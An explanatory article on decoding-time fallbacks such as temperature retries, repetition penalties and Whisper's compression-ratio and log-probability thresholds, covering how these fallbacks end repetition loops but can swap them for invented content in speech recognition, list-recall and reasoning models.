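# Decoding-time fallbacks and their unintended effects on faithfulness

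## How text is decoded, and what can go wrong

Speech recognisers, translation systems, summarisers and chatbots mostly write their output one small piece at a time. Sometimes they get stuck and repeat the same phrase until they reach a length limit. A *decoding-time fallback* is a rule that acts during generation, without retraining the model, to escape or avoid such output. Some rules run the same input again with more randomness, while others make repeated words less likely, compare several candidate outputs, or reject text that looks degenerate. A rule can stop a loop without recovering the words that belonged in its place, and the new output can be a fluent sentence that nobody said. The best documented case is Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model.

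### From scores to text

The small pieces are *tokens*: words, fragments of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. At each step the model takes in the source, if the task has one (a recording, a page image, a document), plus every token it has already produced. It then computes a score, the *logit*, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

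$$p_i = \frac{\exp(u_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(u_j/T)}$$

Here $u_i$ is the logit of token $i$ and $T$ is the *temperature*, a number that whoever runs the model can set. Suppose there are only three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0. At $T = 1$ their probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At $T = 0.5$ the first rises to 0.87 and the last falls to 0.02, while at $T = 2$ the probabilities are 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. A higher temperature moves probability from likely tokens to unlikely ones, whether or not those are good choices.

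*Decoding* is the procedure that turns these probabilities into a text. *Greedy decoding* takes the most probable token at every step. It is also called temperature 0 because the formula approaches greedy decoding as $T$ shrinks toward 0. *Sampling* draws a token at random according to the probabilities. *Nucleus sampling*, or top-p, samples only from the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$ (0.9, say). *Beam search* keeps several partial outputs at each step, extends them all, and returns the one with the best total score.

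### Loops and inventions

In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026) ran nine speech recognisers on about 43,000 English utterances and reported some of the failures. When one speaker read "boyd was not always popular with rank and file officers", Whisper's large-v3 model transcribed it as "the 1st day of the 1st day of the 1st day of". This is a *repetition loop*, in which the same token or phrase recurs far more often than the source or the task warrants. When another speaker read "perhaps you should just grow sea monkeys", the same model wrote "perhaps we should just go and see what happens". Ginjala and colleagues class this as a content hallucination, the usual name in the literature for *invented content*, meaning fluent output with no basis in the source.

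The sea monkeys are not a completely clear example of hallucination, since "go and see" sounds a bit like "grow sea". In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) argue for separating hallucinations from mishearings, such as "the sky" taken for "this guy". Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) found clearer cases in *Careless Whisper*, where about 1% of Whisper transcriptions contained wholly invented phrases or sentences. In one recording they list, the speaker says that a boy was going to take the umbrella. Whisper transcribed this correctly but then added several more sentences, including one in which somebody "killed a number of people".

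*How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) explains that Whisper's decoder is a language model that also receives an encoded version of the audio as input. When the audio carries little evidence, the decoder relies on patterns learned from its training text to choose what comes next. This is clearest in recordings without speech, where the correct transcript is empty and any text is invented. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) uses this fact to measure the problem directly. Barański and colleagues gave large-v3 about 301,000 files of animal sounds, machinery, noise and silence, and it returned words or numbers for 40.3% of them. About a quarter of these outputs were "thank you" and a tenth were "thanks for watching", presumably because Whisper's training data included video captions. Only 9.1% involved looping. Such rates depend heavily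 on what researchers count. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* reports that published figures for the same model on the same audio differ by more than a factor of ten.

Loops and inventions both damage *faithfulness*, the agreement of the output with its source. *Factuality* is agreement with facts about the world, and it is the relevant standard where there is no source text, as when a chatbot answers from memory. If a speaker claims that the Moon is made of cheese and a recogniser silently corrects the claim, the transcript is factual but unfaithful. Researchers use "hallucination" for failures of either sort, which causes confusion. Barański and colleagues think the word suits the false perception of an input, and prefer "confabulation" for most of the general falsehoods of chatbots.

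They also count looping as a type of hallucination, though some earlier work treats it as a separate error. There is a case for this, because a loop is unfaithful too, and this one kept none of the words about Boyd. But loops are much easier to notice. Anyone who reads "the 1st day of" three times in a row knows that something broke and can go back to the recording, whereas a reader has no such reason to doubt "go and see what happens". In *From Loops to Oops*, a study of how language models fail when they lack knowledge, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) likewise regard invented facts as harder to detect than repetition and potentially more harmful.

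Repetition is not always a mistake. In the human text that *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2019) examined, 49% of words had already appeared among the 128 words before them, compared with 62% for a language model's predictions. Speakers also repeat themselves, so telling a faithful transcript of a repetitive clip from a loop requires knowing the true number of repeats. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* therefore tested Whisper on 1,440 clips that each repeat a unit a known number of times, and divided the repeats in the transcript by the repeats in the audio. At the 95th percentile, the ratio was 1.00 for large-v3, an exact match, and 18.3 for the turbo version.

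### Why a loop keeps going

Each token that the decoder picks becomes part of the input for the next step, so a repeated phrase changes the probabilities that follow it. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) gave the classic account of this effect in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*. They had GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI language model, continue a news story about unicorns in the Andes. Beam search kept repeating the name of a Mexican university, while sampling from the full distribution produced gibberish. They also found that the probability of a repeated phrase rose with each repetition for the vast majority of phrases they tried, even randomly chosen ones.

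Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, pasted a sentence into the context up to 100 times and compared the probability of the same word at the same position in each copy. For example, they would compare the probability of "oranges" after "I love" with its probability after "I love oranges. I love". They tested a model of 750 million parameters on 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 strings of random tokens. After a single repetition, more than 90% of the token probabilities had gone up. Further copies raised them more, until they levelled off. The probabilities rose fastest for sentences that were probable to begin with, which is a problem for greedy decoding because it produces probable sentences.

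Newer models behave the same way. Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, repeated passages up to 200 times in eleven open models and found a steep rise over the first few copies, then mostly a slow one. They also put the persistence of loops into a formula. Let $Q_j$ be the probability that the model completes one more copy after $j$ copies, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The probability that a loop of $k$ copies lasts for at least $m$ more is then

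$$P(\text{at least } m \text{ more}) = Q_k \times Q_{k+1} \times \cdots \times Q_{k+m-1}$$

Small changes in token probability greatly affect whether a model keeps repeating a phrase. If each token in a ten-token phrase has probability 0.9, the chance of ten more copies is $0.9^{100}$, or about 3 in 100,000. If each has probability 0.9975, the chance is 78%. Chen and Wang measured a median token probability of roughly 0.9975 after 200 repetitions in the least loop-prone of their models by this measure.

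Nucleus sampling can make a loop permanent. When the loop's next token has probability $p$ or more by itself, the procedure discards every alternative, and if this happens at every position, the loop cannot end. With $p = 0.9$, between 71% and 100% of the test passages reached this state, depending on the model. Sampling from the full distribution never makes a loop inescapable in this way, but it helps little in practice. At temperature 0.6 without any truncation, 53 of 360 attempts by one model at lists, tables and similar structured text still looped to the length limit, compared with 59 under the developers' recommended settings.

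The randomness of nucleus sampling probably keeps most loops from starting but does much less to stop one that is already established. That would reconcile the result above with nucleus sampling's reputation as a cure for repetition. Zhu, Hao and Wang (2023), in *Penalty Decoding*, measured reinforcement in ordinary generation, without planting any copies. Under greedy decoding, about 38% of the four-token sequences in the output were repeats to which the model assigned a higher probability than the time before. With nucleus sampling, the share was under 2%.

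The effect also occurs in speech output. Kim, Godiva and colleagues (2026), in *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations*, studied dialogue models that listen and talk at the same time. The more times they inserted the word "purple" into a model's recent output, the more often the model said it over the next 20 seconds.

What happens inside the network during repetition is less settled. Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, got a language model to produce identical loops in two ways, by letting them arise after ordinary text and by showing the model two copies of the phrase. When the loops arose after ordinary text, the model was confident from the start. When it was shown the copies, its confidence began low and grew, and partly different attention heads (the components that fetch information from elsewhere in the input) were involved. *Understanding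 the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective* (2025) identifies internal features that trigger repetition when researchers activate them artificially, and a survey by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models*, concludes that heads, neurons and features act together. Whisper may be a simpler case. *Beyond Transcription* (2025) reports that intervening on one attention head out of 640 suppressed repetition by 78.1% on 102 utterances prone to looping. That head is in the part of the decoder that consults the audio, which hints that speech loops involve a faulty link to the source, though the sample is small and was chosen for its tendency to loop.

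*Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) attributes the start of loops to imperfect learning. When the next useful step is hard to learn and restating an earlier one is easy, the model tends to restate. The loop then reinforces itself. In the paper's toy experiment, putting looping examples into just 0.1% of the training data drove the probability of continuing a loop towards 1. Others blame repetition in the training text. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (Vera Zúñiga, 2026) compared models of similar size trained on the same corpus and found that some settle on a single repeating token and others do not. Corpus and size therefore cannot fully explain repetition, at least for the very short contexts tested.

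Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, observed that a reasoning model's uncertainty about the next token drops to almost nothing when a loop sets in. A fallback that treats low confidence as the sign of failure will therefore tend to miss loops.

### What the heuristics do

The remedies in use fall into four groups according to what they do to the output.

| Action | Typical heuristics | Mechanism |
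|---|---|---|
| Detect a bad output | Limits on compression ratio or average log-probability | Flag text that is too repetitive, or that the model found too improbable |
| Retry | Temperature fallback | Decode the same input again at a higher temperature |
| Change token scores | Repetition, presence and frequency penalties; n-gram blocking | Lower the scores of tokens that have already appeared, or ban sequences that would recur |
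| Search more widely | Beam search | Compare several partial outputs by total probability |

Systems often combine methods from these four groups, as Whisper does when it detects a problem and then retries. Penalties strong enough to suppress loops also harm formatting and fluency, which *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) describes as an uncomfortable trade-off. All four groups work from the text and the model's own probabilities, and none independently checks the finished text against the source.

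When a heuristic ends a loop, the loop may be replaced by the correct words, by nothing, or by invented text. The standard score for speech recognition, word error rate (WER), is a poor measure of the difference between these outcomes. WER is the number of substituted, deleted and inserted words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. For Boyd's ten-word sentence, the loop of twelve wrong words scores 120%, and a blank output scores 100%. If a retry yields "Boyd was always popular with the other officers", which reverses the meaning, it scores 40%, the best of the three.

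A fair test therefore counts loops, inventions and deletions separately, before and after the heuristic is applied. Ginjala and colleagues did part of this when they sorted the 495 words that Whisper large-v3 inserted into 511 Indian-accented utterances. Of those words, 43% belonged to loops, 48% were mostly harmless function words, and 9.3% were fabrications that changed the meaning. Deletions need the same attention, because penalising recently used words can make the tokens for staying silent relatively more likely. Kim and colleagues noticed this effect and had to add a correction for it. With that correction and a separate fix to the model's memory, repetition in one dialogue model fell from 90% of long conversations to 2.5%. Counting only repetitions would have missed the prolonged silence that still occurred in 47.5% of conversations, down from 85%.

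## What raising the temperature does to loops and to facts

Raising the temperature can break a repetition loop because it takes probability away from the token that would continue it. The softmax formula shows how much. At temperature 1, token $i$ has probability $p_i = e^{u_i}/Z$, where $Z$ is the sum of $e^{u_j}$ over the whole vocabulary. At temperature $T$ the numerator becomes $e^{u_i/T}$, which equals $(p_i Z)^{1/T}$. The factor $Z^{1/T}$ is the same for every token, so it cancels and leaves

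$$p_i(T) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

Sampling at temperature $T$ makes each token's probability proportional to $p^{1/T}$, where $p$ is its probability at temperature 1. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities and a temperature of 2 takes their square roots, before they are rescaled to sum to one. The ranking of the tokens stays the same at every temperature.

Suppose the next token in a loop always has probability 0.90, and the only alternatives are A with 0.06 and B with 0.04. At $T = 1$, the chance of staying in the loop for 50 steps is $0.90^{50}$, or about 0.5%. At $T = 0.5$, the looping token has probability $0.90^2/(0.90^2 + 0.06^2 + 0.04^2) \approx 0.9936$, and the chance of staying for 50 steps rises to about 73%.

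| Temperature | Looping token | A | B | Chance of leaving within 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.994 | 0.004 | 0.002 | 27% |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 99.5% |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.18 | 0.14 | over 99.99% |

Suppose B is the correct word. Only 40% of exits lead to B at $T = 1$, and only 45% do at $T = 2$. Sampling makes an exit from the loop likely, but where it leads depends on the model's relative probabilities for the words that would end the loop.

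Real vocabularies contain tens of thousands of tokens, most of which make no sense at any given point, and raising the temperature increases the probability of these unlikely tokens by the largest factor. Suppose the token that continues a loop has probability 0.9, tokens A and B, which leave the loop, have 0.06 and 0.03, and the remaining 0.01 is spread evenly over 10,000 other tokens. At $T = 1$, one in ten exits from the loop is to one of those 10,000 tokens. The share rises to about 80% at $T = 1.5$ and about 96% at $T = 2$. At $T = 0.5$ the model almost never samples these tokens, but it also rarely leaves the loop.

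Truncation rules such as nucleus sampling remove this tail, which can include the tokens that would end the loop. Chen and Wang show that the result depends on whether truncation or temperature is applied first. The program llama.cpp, widely used to run models on personal computers, truncates first. In the first example, nucleus sampling with $p = 0.9$ then keeps only the looping token, and no temperature can bring A and B back. The transformers library applies the temperature first, so $T = 2$ lowers the looping token's probability to 0.68 and A and B remain available. In this order, a low temperature makes it easier for truncation to remove the alternatives. At $T = 0.7$, a looping token needs an original probability of only about 0.82 to exclude them all.

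The constant 0.90 is also a simplification, because the looping token becomes more probable as the loop repeats. Chen and Wang express this probability as log-odds, the natural logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, which is 2.2 for 0.90. After 200 repeats, their eleven models had median log-odds between 6 and 18. If there is only one alternative to the looping token, temperature divides the log-odds by $T$. At $T = 2$, log-odds of 6 become 3, and the chance of leaving the loop within 50 steps is about 91%. Log-odds of 18 become 9, and the chance is about 0.6%. Raising the temperature therefore works much better early in a loop than after many repeats. A system that decodes the passage again from the start, as Whisper does when it retries, at least discards the repeats from the failed attempt.

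### What takes the place of the repeats

Ivgi and colleagues measured what language models write when they stop repeating. They tested open models from four families (Pythia, OLMo, Llama 2 and Llama 3), along with versions trained to follow instructions. The models had to recall facts from memory, so the study tested factuality.

The main dataset, TriviaFacts, has 95 questions with short lists of well-known answers, such as the colours of the Olympic rings. No list has more than 15 entries, but the prompt is worded as though there were 25 and starts a numbered list. A second dataset, Qampari, has 100 list questions, such as which manga a certain artist drew, with answers from Wikipedia. FakeQampari puts invented names into those questions, so they have no correct answers. BioGeneration contains prompts for biographies of 125 people, from the very famous to the very obscure.

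The researchers marked each fact as correct or hallucinated the first time it appeared. They marked every later appearance as repeated, even if the fact was true. For the biographies, they used an automatic tool to split the text into single claims and check them against Wikipedia.

Under greedy decoding, Pythia-12B, the largest Pythia model, almost always began a list with correct answers, then invented some, and finally repeated itself. Smaller Pythia models mostly repeated themselves, while larger ones gave more correct answers but also more invented ones. On FakeQampari, the share of hallucinated answers rose from about 15% in models with under a billion parameters to over 30% in larger ones.

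Ivgi and colleagues had Pythia-12B answer the TriviaFacts questions at a series of temperatures, with five completions per prompt. As the temperature rose, repeats became rarer, hallucinations became more common, and the number of correct facts fell. They plotted these trends without stating exact figures, and saw the same pattern in other models and with nucleus sampling.

Sampling loses correct facts because it doesn't always choose the most likely token. In their example, the first token of a correct answer has probability 0.51. Greedy decoding always picks that token, while sampling at $T = 1$ picks a different one 49% of the time. The order in which failures occur probably explains much of the rest. By the time Pythia-12B began to repeat itself, it had usually given the correct answers it could recall, so escaping the loop was unlikely to produce another.

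The list format exaggerates how much hallucinations rise as repeats fall. The Olympic rings have only five colours, so a model that lists 25 without repeating itself must get at least twenty wrong. In one test, Ivgi and colleagues removed the number from the prompt. Larger Pythia models still repeated less than small ones (9.7 repeats per list, down from 16.4) and hallucinated more (6.2 per list, up from 2.9), but this test compared model sizes, not temperatures. The fall in correct facts is harder to attribute to the format, because a list of 25 has room for all the true answers.

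Giving the models an alternative to inventing facts helped only some of them. When the prompt included examples of short lists followed by a change of topic, the Llama base models often changed topic too, but Pythia and OLMo still produced more than seven hallucinated facts per list on average. Nearly all the instruction-tuned models hallucinated more facts when the prompt told them to list only facts they were sure of.

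All of these models are old by the standards of late 2026, and stronger ones may be better at stopping when they run out of answers. Ivgi and colleagues also left repetition penalties and faithfulness to a text in the prompt for later work. Their result is good evidence that raising the temperature can replace repetition with made-up facts when a model has run out of knowledge. It is much weaker evidence about loops that start while the model could still give the right answer.

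### Earlier measurements

The trade-off between repetition and factual accuracy was already visible in much older models. In *How Decoding Strategies Affect the Verifiability of Generated Text*, Massarelli, Petroni and colleagues (2019) gave language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters the openings of popular Wikipedia articles. They checked the first five sentences of each continuation against Wikipedia, using an automatic fact checker for all the texts and human annotators for 200 prompts. The table compares greedy decoding with top-k sampling, which draws from the $k$ most probable tokens.

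| Measure | Greedy, automatic check | Top-k, automatic check | Greedy, human check | Top-k, human check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported sentences, share of all | 19.6% | 13.0% | 32.5% | 27.2% |
| The same, counting each fact once | 12.1% | 11.1% | 17.6% | 20.1% |
| Supported share of distinct sentences that Wikipedia confirms or refutes | 77.2% | 69.4% | 41.8% | 41.2% |

Greedy decoding looks better in the first row largely because it repeated true sentences. When each fact counts only once, most of the advantage disappears in the automatic check, and top-k sampling does better in the human check. The last row shows precision, where greedy decoding scored eight percentage points higher in the automatic check, but the human annotators found almost no difference. The annotators' judgement deserves more weight because the automatic checker caught fewer than 6% of the sentences they marked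 as refuted.

This does not show that randomness is harmless. Massarelli and colleagues tuned each method to produce as many distinct supported facts as possible, and the best value of $k$ was 2, so top-k sampling chose only between the two most probable tokens. According to the automatic measures, accuracy fell as $k$ increased.

Lee, Ping and colleagues (2022), in *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation*, tested a looser setting, nucleus sampling with $p = 0.9$, on models from 126 million to 530 billion parameters. One of their error measures was the share of named entities in the output that did not appear in the relevant Wikipedia article. With factually correct prompts, the largest model's error rate rose from 20.9% under greedy decoding to 33.3% under nucleus sampling, while its repetition rate fell from 15.9% to 0.1%. The smallest model's error rate rose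 from 48.6% to 63.7%, and its repetition rate fell from 59.1% to 0.6%.

One of their examples starts from the true statement that shortness of breath is a symptom of lung cancer. Greedy decoding gave an estimate of the number of new cases in the United States, then repeated that sentence until it reached the length limit. Nucleus sampling produced the more natural but less trustworthy continuation that this "would make an oxygen mask one of the more popular treatments".

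Lee and colleagues did not score distinct facts separately, so repetition may inflate greedy decoding's score here, as it did in 2019. Their measure agreed fairly well with one expert's judgements of 200 outputs (a correlation of −0.77, where a perfect error measure would reach −1), but less well with a majority vote that included ordinary annotators (−0.46).

They also asked where in a sentence the randomness does its damage. Almost any opening word can lead to a true sentence, but after "Samuel Witwer's father is" few continuations are true. Their method, factual-nucleus sampling, therefore shrinks the nucleus as a sentence goes on. For the $t$-th token of a sentence the threshold is

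$$p_t = \max\{\omega,\ p \times \lambda^{t-1}\}$$

With $p = 0.9$, $\lambda = 0.9$ and $\omega = 0.3$, the threshold starts at 0.9, reaches its floor of 0.3 at the twelfth token, and returns to 0.9 after a full stop. On a 1.3-billion-parameter model, these settings gave an entity error of 42.1%, close to the 39.9% of greedy decoding and well below the 52.4% of ordinary nucleus sampling. Repetition was 7.1%, compared with 33.1% for greedy decoding and 0.2% for nucleus sampling.

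Massarelli and colleagues had found something similar when they sampled only the first token of each sentence and finished the sentence with beam search. This almost doubled the variety of the text compared with beam search alone, and precision in the automatic check stayed at about the level of greedy decoding. Neither group varied the temperature, but both results suggest that using a single high temperature for a whole passage is crude, because it adds as much randomness at a name or a date as at the start of a sentence, where a different choice would usually do no harm.

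### Loops in reasoning models

Loops became a serious problem again with reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. Developers generally advise against running these models greedily. Pipis and colleagues cite the download pages of two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, which recommend a temperature high enough to avoid looping. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) puts the usual recommendation between 0.6 and 1.

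Pipis and colleagues tested nine open reasoning models on the problems from the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for high-school students. They sampled 20 responses per problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1, without the presence penalties that some developers also recommend. They counted a response as looping if the same 30-token sequence appeared at least 20 times.

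Every model looped at temperature 0. Three versions of Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's output looped in 76%, 49% and 37% of responses, with the smallest version looping most. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30%, while QwQ-32B, the larger "teacher" model whose output it was trained on, looped in 4%. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped more often on hard problems (51% of responses) than on easy ones (13%).

Loosening the strict definition to ten tokens repeated ten times would raise QwQ-32B's rate to 49%, but nearly all the additional cases that Pipis and colleagues inspected were harmless, such as the reuse of an algebraic expression.

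As the temperature rose, looping largely disappeared, but the student models still wrote much longer responses than their teacher. This suggests that they still had difficulty with the same steps even when they didn't loop. In a problem that illustrates this difficulty, twelve letters are paired at random into six two-letter words, and the task is to find the probability that the alphabetically last word contains G. OpenThinker3-1.5B got stuck restating that the letters in each word are in alphabetical order.

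Pipis and colleagues cut the student's working just before the final loop and had both models continue from there. Under greedy decoding, the student looped in all five attempts and the teacher in none. They then sampled 50 continuations from each model and had GPT-5 judge whether each contained at least one insight needed for the solution. At temperature 0.7, one of the student's continuations did, compared with 34 of the teacher's. At temperature 1, the counts were 8 and 32. Raising the temperature helped the student, but in most cases it only replaced a loop with other unproductive text. The test used a single problem and an AI judge, so the exact numbers matter less than the size of the gap.

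A toy experiment by Pipis and colleagues makes the reason clearer. They trained small networks on walks through a maze in which one junction leads to five paths, only one of them right. At every step, the training walks moved on with probability 0.7 and returned to the start with probability 0.3. The right path proved too hard to learn, and a model that cannot distinguish the five paths gives each a probability of 0.7/5 = 0.14. Returning to the start, at 0.3, is then the most probable move, so greedy decoding chooses it repeatedly.

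In the temperature formula, raising the temperature increases the probability of the right path from 0 under greedy decoding to only 0.14 at $T = 1$, and never above one in six, since there are six options. In a version of the task where the training walks sometimes tried wrong paths, the model's walks at $T = 1$ were 2.7 times as long as a perfect learner's. The model reached the goal in 72% of cases, while a perfect learner nearly always would.

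In another version, all five paths were equally likely in the training walks, so the model had nothing difficult to learn at the junction. It still developed slight preferences and kept returning to the same wrong paths, so greedy decoding succeeded only 44% of the time. A positive temperature raised success to about 99%, with walks no longer than a perfect learner's. Raising the temperature can therefore fix the problem when the model already gives good continuations nearly enough probability. Pipis and colleagues call temperature a stopgap because, when the model has not learned the right step, a higher temperature ends the loop but the next step is still a guess.

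Studies from 2026 suggest that raising the temperature reduces loops in reasoning but does not eliminate them. *When Reasoning Supervision Hurts* (2026) examined models that reason about short stories and then review them against 14 criteria. Of 4,007 failed outputs, 88.6% contained loops in the reasoning. On a sample of 200 stories, Qwen3-8B looped 29 times under greedy decoding and 9 times at temperature 1. Duan and colleagues found that loops of numbers in particular persisted at temperature 1. Citing earlier work, they add that a higher temperature often lowers accuracy and leads to hallucinations.

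A model can loop less and still give a worse answer. Chen and Wang asked two models for tables, lists and other structured text, first with the developers' recommended settings (temperature 0.6 with truncation) and then at temperature 1 without truncation. The number of outputs that looped to the length limit fell from 59 to 24 out of 360 for Qwen3-4B, and from 54 to 0 for Llama-3.1-8B. On average, Qwen3-4B produced more of the requested items (40%, up from 34%), but Llama-3.1-8B produced fewer (47%, down from 66%). The test changed truncation along with temperature, so some of Llama-3.1-8B's decline may come from the unlikely tokens that truncation normally removes.

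*Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (2026) tested a way to raise the temperature without sampling from the long tail of improbable tokens. It used a strict truncation rule but always kept the two most probable tokens, so that the model could still leave a loop. At temperature 1 this changed almost nothing, because the second token often had a probability of about one in a million. Temperature 2 in effect takes the square root of that probability, raising it to about one in a thousand, which is enough to end a loop in a long text. Loops that lasted to the end fell from 75% to 2%, but the judged quality of the texts, which ran to about 16,000 tokens, stayed the same. The loops had been only the most obvious sign that the models could not write well at that length with any sampling method.

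### Speech recognisers with missing audio

In speech recognition, unlike these tasks, the right words are in the recording, if the decoder can make them out. To test what happens when part of a recording is missing, Ginjala and colleagues silenced several pieces, totalling 30% of the audio, in about 26,000 short recordings of American speakers. They then sorted the words that each recogniser inserted. They ran all the models greedily, without Whisper's usual retries at higher temperatures.

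| Model | Inserted words | Share of insertions in loops | WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper small | 51,797 | 86% | 57.8% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 10,365 | 35% | 36.8% |
| Granite-Speech 8B | 10,187 | 49–57% (range for both sizes) | 38.4% |
| Granite-Speech 2B | 7,689 | 49–57% (range for both sizes) | 43.4% |
| Canary-Qwen 2.5B | 4,552 | 30% | 35.8% |
| Qwen3-ASR 1.7B | 1,353 | 3% | 33.9% |

The percentages are shares of inserted words, not of all errors, so they cover few of the errors made by a model like Qwen3-ASR, which inserted very few words but still got about a third of the words wrong.

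Loops made up under 2% of the insertions from Wav2Vec2, an older recogniser that turns sound into letters without a language model. Ginjala and colleagues take this as strong evidence that loops come from the decoder. But a powerful language model in the decoder is not enough to cause them, since Qwen3-ASR has one and hardly loops. They suggest that the difference comes from how much each system compresses the audio before the decoder receives it. Qwen3-ASR compresses it little, Canary-Qwen more, and Granite-Speech heavily, and their loop shares rise in the same order. The explanation is plausible, but the systems also differ in their training data, so the comparison cannot establish that compression is the cause.

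Loops also account for nearly all of the difference in insertions between the two Whisper models. Without loops, Whisper small would have about 7,300 insertions and large-v3 about 6,700. So even a fallback that deleted every loop and put nothing in its place would leave thousands of unsupported words in each model's transcripts. Large-v3 would have about five times as many as Qwen3-ASR.

Changing the audio can also move the failures from one group of speakers to another. On a different set of recordings, Ginjala and colleagues inserted silence equal to 75% of each utterance's length. Large-v3's insertions fell from 9.6% to 2.6% of words for speakers with Indian accents, apparently because the silence disrupted the loops their speech had triggered before. For speakers from England, insertions rose from 0.8% to 22.1%.

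Every run used greedy decoding, so these results cannot show what a higher temperature would have done. It could not have restored the silenced audio. A second attempt might recover the missing words if they are easy to guess from the rest of the sentence, but otherwise any fluent phrase that sampling produces is a guess.

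## The thresholds that decide an output has failed

A system that retries needs a rule for deciding when an output has failed. Whisper transcribes a long recording in windows of up to 30 seconds. After each window, the program running the model checks three numbers.

| Signal | Default limit | What happens beyond the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Compression ratio, a measure of repetition | Above 2.4 | Whisper decodes the window again at a higher temperature |
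| Average log-probability, a measure of confidence | Below −1 | The same |
| No-speech probability | Above 0.6, if the average log-probability is also below −1 | Whisper treats the window as silent and drops the text |

OpenAI's paid transcription service can return the compression ratio and average log-probability of every segment (OpenAI, *Create transcription*), so developers can also apply their own limits.

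### Repetition, measured by compression

Compression software saves space by replacing repeated text with a short reference to an earlier copy. Whisper runs each transcript through zlib, a standard compression library, and divides the sizes:

$$R = \frac{\text{bytes in the text}}{\text{bytes after compression}}$$

"Thank you." written five times, with spaces between the copies, takes 54 bytes. zlib stores the first copy and the first letter of the second one character at a time. It then adds an instruction of about two bytes to go back 11 characters and copy 42. With some fixed overhead, the result is 22 bytes, so the ratio is 2.45 and the output fails, even if the speaker really did say "thank you" five times. Four copies take 43 bytes and also compress to 22, so the ratio is 1.95 and the output passes.

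| Text | Bytes | Compressed | Ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Thanks for watching!" | 20 | 28 | 0.71 | Passes |
| "the 1st day of", three times | 44 | 26 | 1.69 | Passes |
| "Thank you.", four times | 43 | 22 | 1.95 | Passes |
| "Thank you.", five times | 54 | 22 | 2.45 | Fails |
| "thank you", five times | 49 | 21 | 2.33 | Passes |
| "thank you", six times | 59 | 21 | 2.81 | Fails |

"Thank you" repeated five times fails the compression check with capitals and full stops but passes without them. An invented "Thanks for watching!" is far below the limit, because zlib's overhead makes the compressed version of such a short text larger than the original. The loop that replaced the sentence about Boyd also passes, because three copies of a four-word phrase are too few to exceed the limit.

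Longer loops are easy to catch. Ten copies of "Thank you." have a compression ratio of 4.95. The GDELT Project's *Experiments with Whisper ASR model parameters* quotes Whisper's creators, who describe a repeat loop as the most common failure and say it probably triggers this check.

The compression-ratio check can miss a loop at the end of a long passage because the ratio is calculated over the whole window. Suppose 300 bytes of ordinary transcribed speech compress to 200. Ten copies of "Thank you." at the end add 110 bytes to the text but only about 15 to the compressed version, so the ratio is about 1.9 and the window passes.

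The compression limit of 2.4 is also more likely to reject a correct transcript in Hindi than in English, because ordinary Hindi text compresses better. zlib works on bytes, and in UTF-8 each letter of Devanagari, the script of Hindi, takes three bytes, of which the first two hardly vary.

### Confidence, averaged over the window

The average log-probability of an output with $n$ tokens is

$$\bar{\ell} = \frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{i=1}^{n+1} \ln p_i$$

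where $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the $i$-th token. The extra term is for the marker that ends the text. Whisper uses the probabilities at temperature 1 here, whatever temperature it sampled at, so a retry has to meet the same standard as the first attempt. An average of −1 corresponds to a typical token probability of $e^{-1}$, or about 0.37.

This average can stay within the limit even when a few words are improbable. If 17 of 20 tokens have probability 0.95 and the other three have 0.05, the average is −0.49, well inside the limit. The output would fail only if at least seven of the 20 tokens had probability 0.05. The three improbable tokens could easily be an invented name or a wrong number in an otherwise correct sentence.

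Models assign such high probabilities to the tokens in a loop that the loop can hide a bad start. Five tokens with probability 0.05 have an average log-probability of −3.0, but if 45 looping tokens with probability 0.99 follow them, the average for the whole output rises to −0.31. Detecting loops therefore depends mostly on the compression check, while the log-probability check mainly catches text with low probability throughout. Such text can still be correct, for instance when a speaker with a poor microphone reads out a list of unfamiliar names.

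Short, confident inventions pass both checks.

### Silence, and a faulty shortcut

Before Whisper writes any text for a window, it assigns a probability to a special token that means there is no speech. The program reads this probability but never lets the model output the token. The probability alone doesn't reliably indicate silence, so the program drops the text only when the probability is high and the text's average log-probability is below −1.

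That second condition keeps real speech that the model has wrongly rated as silence, but it also keeps text that the model invents with high confidence. If a silent window has a no-speech probability of 0.95 and the model writes "Thank you." with an average log-probability of −0.4, the text stays in the transcript.

*The Sound of Silence* (Healy, 2025) collects examples of text that Whisper users have found in transcripts of silent recordings. The Arabic example was a credit to the translator Nancy Qunqar, the German one was a subtitling credit for the broadcaster ZDF, and the Romanian one was a reminder to like and subscribe. None of these phrases contains repetition that the compression check could catch.

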